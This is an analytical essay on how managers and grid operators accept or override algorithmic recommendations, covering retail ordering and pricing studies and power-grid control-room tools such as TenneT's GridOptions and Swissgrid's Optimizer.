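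Choi and colleagues studied a product category in which managers overrode 48% of recommendations. They judged that managers made the right decision in 53% of all cases. In another 38%, managers overrode the model when they probably shouldn't have, and in about 10% they let a recommendation stand that they might have improved.

The article presents this as a case for human judgement, but the figures suggest that about four in five overrides (38 out of 48) were unnecessary. If the model was right in all 38 cases, accepting every recommendation would have been right about 80% of the time. These scores are estimates, because there are no sales data for a part that a store never stocked.

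Choi and colleagues find that managers did add something with new products and with products whose demand was volatile, where past sales are a poor guide. Managers also overrode slightly more often in these cases. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, which would raise an override rate of 48% to only about 50%. Managers seem to have had some sense of when to override, but they did so nearly as often when they had less to add.

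Incentives explain some of the bad overrides. The company owned some of the stores, while independent owners ran others and paid for their own stock. Managers overrode recommendations about equally often for both kinds, but only 7% of the overrides for company stores reduced the stock, compared with 37% for independent stores. Independent owners were more careful with cash and suspected that the model was a way to sell them more parts. Managers who gave in to these owners often left out parts that would probably have sold.

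At Zara, by contrast, managers' pay depended on the revenue the system was maximising, yet they often overrode the system. Better incentives may therefore be necessary but not enough.

Both studies of car parts found that people add the most value with new or growing products, while the demand-planning experiment found that heavy human input did the most harm with new ones. The tasks may explain the difference, because judging whether a product will outsell the model's forecast is easier than judging by how much. A merchant who keeps a growing part on the shelf has already seen some sales and makes a single yes-or-no choice. The forecasters had to estimate how much would sell, sometimes from almost no history, and those with the most freedom could change the estimate at six points.

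### Rejecting advice when it is most accurate

Selective overriding means accepting advice where the system is strong and questioning it where it is weak. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a Bauer Human-Centered AI Lab study of store managers' ordering, found the opposite. Managers kept postponing orders that the system recommended and hurried to order when it recommended waiting. When they did follow a recommendation to order, they tended to order more than it advised.

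Managers departed from the advice most when it was most precise and following it would have helped most. They were more inclined to comply when it was least precise and their own judgement would have been most valuable. The researchers call this the "compliance trap". They suggest that managers rely on the system when demand is erratic and the task feels hard, and on themselves when demand is steady and the task feels easy. But erratic demand is also harder for the system to forecast.

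If this pattern is general, adherence is a poor guide to the quality of advice. A company that saw managers follow the system more closely for erratic products might conclude that the system worked best there, when managers were following it because they had no ideas of their own.

McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) reported more encouraging results. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* examined about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that moved from a conventional forecasting model to an AI-based one. Planners generally lowered forecasts that were too high and raised ones that were too low. As the forecasts improved over time, planners made smaller adjustments.

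At the retailer, the forecasting system's label and technology changed at the same time, so the records can't show whether planners cared that the new system was AI. McKinley and colleagues therefore added two laboratory experiments that separated the label from performance. People made larger adjustments after poor forecasts from a system called AI than after equally poor forecasts from a traditional model. The researchers think people expect more from AI and are more disappointed when it fails.

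The two studies may be compatible. The planners were responding to a system that improved over time, and they could compare its recent forecasts with sales. The store managers' behavior varied with how hard the ordering task was at the time. A manager can notice that a system has improved since last year and still think she doesn't need it for a product that sells the same amount every week.

Large adjustments also take time. McKinley warns that managers may waste energy scrutinising AI forecasts when they could be adding information from other sources, such as news of a strike at a supplier. His colleague Aloysius recommends that planners step in only when they know of such an event. This would reduce the number of decisions, but planners would have to distinguish such information from a hunch.

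### Overriding to save work

At Zara, overriding a price recommendation could save managers some work, although the theory section treated accepting as the easier option. Managers had hundreds of prices to set every week. Under the company's rules, once two groups of similar products had the same price, they had to be priced the same for the rest of the sale. A manager who cut one price to match another had one fewer decision to make every week after that. The recommendations kept more prices apart because that brought in more revenue.

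Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that managers at Zara's own stores were 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the system's recommendation with each extra price category in a product group. Their overrides usually resulted in fewer categories than the system recommended. This is consistent with managers reducing their own workload, although they could also have been following their old rule without thinking about effort.

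Franchise managers did the reverse. Each extra category made them about 1.5 points less likely to override, perhaps because they were leaving the harder problems to the system. The evidence for this result is weaker, and Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca can only guess why the two groups differed. Managers of Zara's own stores all worked at its headquarters and could compare themselves with one another, so they may have felt more need to prove their worth. The number of prices is also only a stand-in for workload, since the study didn't time the managers or ask how hard they found the job.

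A recommendation can also save thinking but add physical work. In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi ran a field experiment with a company that operates drinks vending machines in Japan. Each week, an algorithm advised workers on which products to put in each machine. According to an account published by the business school of HKUST in Hong Kong (2022), workers didn't want to follow the advice even though the company rewarded them for higher sales. The main reason they gave was the extra work, presumably because changing a machine's products takes longer than refilling it with the same ones.

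Workers became more willing to follow the algorithm once it took their own sales forecasts into account. That could be because the advice got better, because workers felt it was partly theirs, or because it now agreed more often with what they wanted to do.

The effort of overriding may also help explain why override rates differ so much between companies. At Zalando, where a price took effect unless a manager intervened, managers changed about 7% of prices. At Zara, where managers confirmed every price, they changed 39% to 54% of recommended prices. The companies differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to treat a low override rate as a sign of trust.

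### Busy periods and time saved

People might rely on advice more when they are busy, and so decide faster. Override records seldom include how long each decision took, so the clearest test is a laboratory experiment. In *Algorithm Reliance* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2026), participants served a queue of simulated customers by recommending a joke to each one. Customers arrived at random during five-minute rounds, and participants earned bonuses for good recommendations and for moving the queue along. The groups differed in whether customers arrived quickly or slowly, and in whether participants had a good algorithm, a poor one or none.

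Participants were more willing to use the algorithm's advice when it was better and when customers arrived faster. But they served customers faster than people without an algorithm only when both conditions held, although working faster would have benefited them in every group. *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*, a University of Michigan account of the study, puts the number of participants at roughly 400 and describes them as averse to using algorithmic advice to make fast decisions. So people can accept a recommendation and still spend as long thinking about it as they would without one.

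The group with the good algorithm and the long queue became especially quick in later rounds, when they increasingly accepted the advice by default, as the theory of checking predicts. At least part of the time saved therefore came from thinking less. The customers were imaginary, though, and the stakes were low.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration in Gig Work* reports a large randomised experiment at Instacart, a grocery delivery platform, with a tool that helps shoppers find and pick products in the store. The tool made shoppers 3.29% more efficient and improved the quality of their work by 3.83%. It helped more when tasks were complex and when shoppers had a high workload. More experienced shoppers gained more from it. Less skilled shoppers also caught up somewhat with the others, though they needed experience to get the full benefit.

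These gains are modest but more convincing than most because the company assigned the tool at random and measured the work directly. Advice on where to find an item is also easy to check, since the shopper can see at once whether it is there. A price recommendation cannot be checked as quickly, so similar savings in pricing or stocking are far from certain.

The tool also increased the volume of work on the platform by 3.16% and made shoppers 32.5% more likely to work in several stores. If shoppers used the time they saved to take on more orders, each order may have become easier without making the working day shorter or less tiring.

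## Case studies of recommendation tools in power-grid control rooms

The evidence from control rooms consists mostly of descriptions of tools and a few small user tests. The people who run a national electricity grid work in small teams, and their mistakes can black out a region, so nobody runs experiments on them like Zalando's, where a retailer can compare thousands of good and bad pricing decisions.

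### Overloaded lines and thousands of possible switches

Control-room operators have to keep the power on every line below a limit and check that it would stay below that limit if any one component failed, a test engineers call N-1. Planners therefore usually treat only about half of the physical capacity as usable, according to *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis on the Dutch grid company TenneT. A grid that exceeds its limits is congested, and an overload can set off a chain of failures.

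Grid companies can relieve congestion by paying power stations to produce more or less. According to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026), managing congestion cost €2.9 billion in Germany in 2024. A much cheaper remedy is to change the route the electricity takes. Opening a switch called a busbar coupler splits a substation into two parts, which shifts power from some lines to others. Yet *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that grid companies hardly use this method, because it is difficult to find the right configuration for a particular situation.

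The difficulty comes from the number of combinations. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of nine substations can be split in five ways and that an operator may split up to three at once. She then has about 11,400 configurations to choose from, and she could choose a different one each hour.

Choosing an action is only part of a grid operator's workload. Koster watched eight TenneT operators over two half-shifts. Their forecasts ran only every one to three hours, gave no reasons for the problems they predicted and sometimes disagreed with live measurements. When congestion appeared that no forecast had predicted, the senior operator quickly isolated part of the grid, then searched through several systems to find the cause. Koster found that such cross-checking took a great deal of time and mental effort. Recommended switching actions calculated from the same forecasts would not remove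 that work.

### How GridOptions turns a forecast into options

TenneT built GridOptions to help with the choice of switches. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues (2024), in *GridOptions Tool*, describe a first version for nine substations in part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid. Operators use it in the evening to prepare for the next day. The calculation works as follows:

1. The program takes a model of the grid and a forecast of the power entering and leaving it through the next day.
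2. It uses a fast approximation to estimate the load on each line, for every permitted configuration and time step, with the grid intact and after each possible failure.
3. It keeps configurations that stay within the limits, and favors those that remain usable for much of the day.
4. It joins these into strategies, each of which sets the configuration for every time step. To find good ones, it gives random weights to five goals and looks for the best strategies under each set of weights.
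5. It groups similar strategies and picks 20 to 30 that differ in the substations they use and the goals they serve best.
6. It recalculates the line loads for these strategies with the more accurate simulator that operators already use.

Two of the five goals are to keep line loads low when the grid is intact and to keep them low after a failure. The other three keep the plan simple by limiting switching times, open couplers and changes from one configuration to the next. Because the weights are random, nobody has to decide in advance how much extra switching a lighter load is worth. With GridOptions, the operator makes that kind of judgement, which was hidden in the salting screen's assumed costs.

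*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) breaks the operator's work with the tool into 20 steps. In the first ten, the operator opens the tool, selects the forecast and looks at the default strategy, in which all couplers stay closed. Yellow and red cells mark the congested hours, and a second table shows which lines would be overloaded and by how much.

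Up to this point she has used only a forecast. In the other ten steps she decides that the grid needs action, adds the alternative strategies to the table and compares them. She then checks the line loads under her preferred strategy and opens a drawing of the substation to see which switches to change. The tool doesn't operate the switches, so she has to arrange the switching with colleagues.

With a forecast alone, she would still need the first ten steps, and would then have to think of a remedy and simulate it. GridOptions therefore saves effort only if comparing its strategies takes less work than finding one, and neither paper measured this.

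### Why operators see the same options every day

The version that TenneT first deployed evaluates a fixed shortlist of strategies against each day's forecast instead of generating new options every evening. The full calculation takes too long to run daily, and operators have to understand an unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before they can use it. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues feared that a new set every day would lead to "cognitive overload". The team updates the shortlist perhaps once a month, after going through new strategies with the operators.

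In an invented example, an operator needs ten minutes to understand each strategy. Learning 20 new ones would take her more than three hours every evening. If the same 20 stayed on the list for a month, learning them would take an average of about seven minutes a day. The model of list length in the theory section treats every list as new, so it leaves out this time saving.

However, a fixed list may lack the best strategy for an unusual day, when the operator most needs help. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues don't report how much this limits the tool, but they do report that fairly simple strategies can often cut the load on congested lines by 10–20%, and that the tool's strategies are significantly better than the ones operators often consider. These effects are calculated and don't show how often operators adopted the strategies. The researchers leave a detailed analysis of many congested days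 to a later article.

Faster computing could remove the first reason for the fixed list. IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026) reports that a new in-house platform runs TenneT's standard security calculations at least ten times faster. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* describes a search that evaluates tens of thousands of configurations on graphics processors. Planners at two European grid companies are testing it. The second reason would remain, because faster computing won't help operators learn unfamiliar strategies any faster.

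### Eight operators and a workload score of zero

All eight senior operators who use GridOptions took part in the 2025 evaluation. In the first round, each filled in a questionnaire on trust and worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. In the second, three of them carried out a few broader tasks while being recorded, then rated their workload and the tool's usability.

| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
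|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust in AI support | 69 | 8 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 0 | 3 |
| Usability | 92 | 3 |

The success score is good evidence that operators can use the tool. None of the eight operators failed a task. Four completed every task without help, two had a question about the substation drawings, and two asked for help more often. TenneT had no other users to test, so the result describes its own control room well. It is weaker evidence about other control rooms. Even if nearly a third of operators elsewhere would fail, a random group of eight would contain no failures about one time in twenty.

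The workload score is much harder to interpret. The researchers chose two of the three raters because they had done best in the first round, so that unfamiliarity with the tool wouldn't affect the ratings. They chose the third, who had weaker results, as a check. This selection is reasonable for studying practised use, but it favors people who found the tool easy. All three gave a workload rating of zero, the lowest possible score. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues want the scores to serve as a baseline for later releases, but the scale can't show whether a later release is easier to use because no rating can fall below zero.

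The study did not compare GridOptions with working from the forecast alone, so the score can't show that the options reduced workload. The operators may have found the evening analysis easy before GridOptions existed. A single session also can't show how the workload changes over months of use. The one hint of a change with practice in the recordings is that operators sometimes skipped the substation drawing because they already knew which switches the strategy involved. Familiar options probably do take less effort, but skipping steps for this reason can also lead operators to stop checking.

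The evaluation provides no evidence about over-reliance either. The paper's introduction repeats the claim that this format reduces both over- and under-reliance, but none of the tasks included a poor recommendation. The researchers acknowledge this and add that stress or a high workload might have led to different results. In the flight-diversion experiment, pilots over-relied on the top airport in a ranked list, so offering several options is not enough to prevent this.

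Viebahn, who works at TenneT, led both the evaluation and the earlier paper describing the tool. The operators may have rated a colleague's project more favorably than they would an outside product, though their moderate trust scores suggest they weren't simply being polite.

TenneT can't recruit many more senior operators, but it could collect more decisions from each. The eight operators could work with only the forecast tables on some evenings, chosen at random, and with the strategies on others. Ten evenings each would provide 80 timed decisions and let TenneT compare each operator's decisions with and without the strategies. Harmless practice cases that included a flawed strategy would show whether operators noticed the flaw.

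### A recommendation that took longer to read than the problem took to solve

An American study, *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022), included a comparison but had only one participant. It tested ACAT, an early prototype from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. ACAT recommends a sequence of actions when the failure of one component would cause violations elsewhere. It uses a neural network and a search through known stable states of the grid, and shows the recommendation as text on a large monitor.

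The participant worked in a replica control room on parts of three days, with training on the first. He solved seven problems on a simulated grid, each with and without ACAT, and never saw the same problem twice in one day. The researchers recorded his heartbeat because the intervals between beats tend to vary less as mental effort rises. They also scored his solutions for how much he had changed the grid and for any violations that remained.

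| Measure | Result with ACAT, compared with working unaided |
|---|---|
| Workload from heartbeat (six problems) | Higher in three, lower in one, mixed in two |
| Workload from NASA-TLX | Very little difference on average |
| Time taken | Generally longer, but not significantly |
| Changes made to the grid | More in four problems, fewer in two, about the same in one |
| Remaining violations | None in most problems, with or without ACAT |
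| Trust | Lower than his trust in the written procedures in five of seven problems |

In the debriefing, the operator said that interpreting ACAT's advice took longer than solving the problem without it, and he ignored the advice in many trials. The tool identified locations by number, while operators know substations by name, so he had to translate every recommendation. It also too often recommended cutting off customers' electricity, which operators do only as a last resort and which he never needed to do to solve a problem.

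The study had only one participant, so it can't show how operators in general would respond. He also met each problem twice, and solved one of them from memory. On the problem where ACAT seemed most useful, he found a better solution with the tool, but he had already worked through that problem without it. Judging by his heartbeat, he seemed to put in slightly less effort with ACAT that time, but he rated mental demand, time pressure and effort as higher. Matthews and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement between workload measures.

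The study is still useful for interpreting the GridOptions score. The participant's average ratings for mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration were all below 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. They barely changed when he used ACAT, although he found its advice a burden. Experienced operators may rate most routine problems as easy whatever tool they use, in which case a low rating is weak evidence about the tool.

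ACAT's flaws were also fairly basic. A version that used substation names and followed normal practice would be quicker to check, and the theory of checking suggests operators would then have more reason to look at it. They would also need time to learn how reliable it was, which the participant said he hadn't had.

### Usage and savings

The papers on GridOptions don't report how often operators adopt its strategies or how much money this saves, though TenneT may well have such figures. The best published evidence covers similar tools elsewhere. *Network Topology Optimisation*, a 2025 report by Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, found that 13 grid companies were using such tools at least in part. It also reports that one tool in North America had saved $100 million in congestion costs, but doesn't give the period or how often operators followed the tool's advice.

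In most of these companies, a support team runs the calculations and advises the operators. NESO judged the interfaces too underdeveloped for control rooms. Using a support team could reduce the operators' workload by moving some of it to colleagues, so a study that measured workload only in the control room would overstate the total reduction.

The savings also depend on how many actions operators can carry out. NESO cites studies in which intensive optimisation cut the cost of grid constraints by up to 50%, but the plans required more simultaneous actions than an operator could execute. Grid companies have long used one switching action at a time, and in rare cases two. NESO estimates that considering two or three at a time would save a further 1–3%, or up to about £75 million a year in Britain.

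Operators also have to carry out every action in an optimal set, because the calculated benefit doesn't apply if they do only some of them. This is the partial adherence problem from the theory section. GridOptions reduces this risk by allowing at most three open couplers and including strategies that need little switching.

### From unused advice to an autopilot at Swissgrid

Swissgrid, the Swiss grid company, also found that operators didn't have time for advice. Its operators have to keep electricity generation and consumption equal at every moment. When the two differ, the operators activate control energy, which is reserve power available at short notice. They have to predict the size of the imbalance and choose the cheapest source.

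*Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, a company blog post by Steiner, describes how Swissgrid's AI tool, the Optimizer, first gave operators recommendations. They hardly used it, partly because it took so much time. Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to help, which raised usage. Between January and May 2025, Swissgrid turned the tool into an autopilot that chooses and activates control energy without waiting for approval. Operators now monitor the grid and regularly check the results.

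In terms of the four stages of automation, Swissgrid moved from recommending actions to carrying them out automatically, so operators no longer had to judge each recommendation. This probably suits control energy better than substation switching, because operators make balancing decisions under time pressure and can compare the options largely by price. GridOptions users, by contrast, have an evening to weigh conflicting goals.

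Steiner is a communication manager at Swissgrid, and his post gives no figures for costs, errors or workload. The teams' shared goal was to maximise the usage rate, but an autopilot achieves this by design, so a high rate isn't evidence that its choices are good. Operators also have to notice when the autopilot goes wrong, and the heart-sound experiment showed how poorly people can do that. Steiner doesn't say whether operators still practise activating control energy themselves.

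### Hypervision, a proposal for a two-way interface

Some grid companies and researchers want to give operators more influence over the recommendations, and call their proposal hypervision. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe an interface that would combine information from many screens and organise it around tasks rather than alarms. They also list features that GridOptions lacks, such as showing how uncertain its results are and letting operators enter their own plan to compare with the recommended ones.

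*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) sketches how an operator and the system might work together at three points. The day before, if forecasts disagree, the operator would ask for strategies under two of them and have the system test each strategy against the other forecast. Closer to the event, she would fix the configuration of one substation and ask the system to search for improvements elsewhere, building a series of plans in case conditions got worse. After a sudden failure, she would limit the search to one region and a few minutes, then choose a plan.

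This would let her use knowledge that the system lacks, such as a reason to avoid a certain substation tonight. It might also help with a problem that Koster saw in the control room, since the system would keep recalculating with updated forecasts and warn her if a plan stopped working.

Running new searches could also add to an operator's work, because each one produces another set of results to read, whereas a fixed shortlist requires her to compare strategies she already knows. Koster and colleagues recognise this, and their prototype screen includes a panel for tracking the searches an operator has requested. They based the design on sessions in TenneT's control room, but their paper reports no trial in which operators used it. Koster's thesis describes hypervision as a vision that tools and working practices don't yet support.
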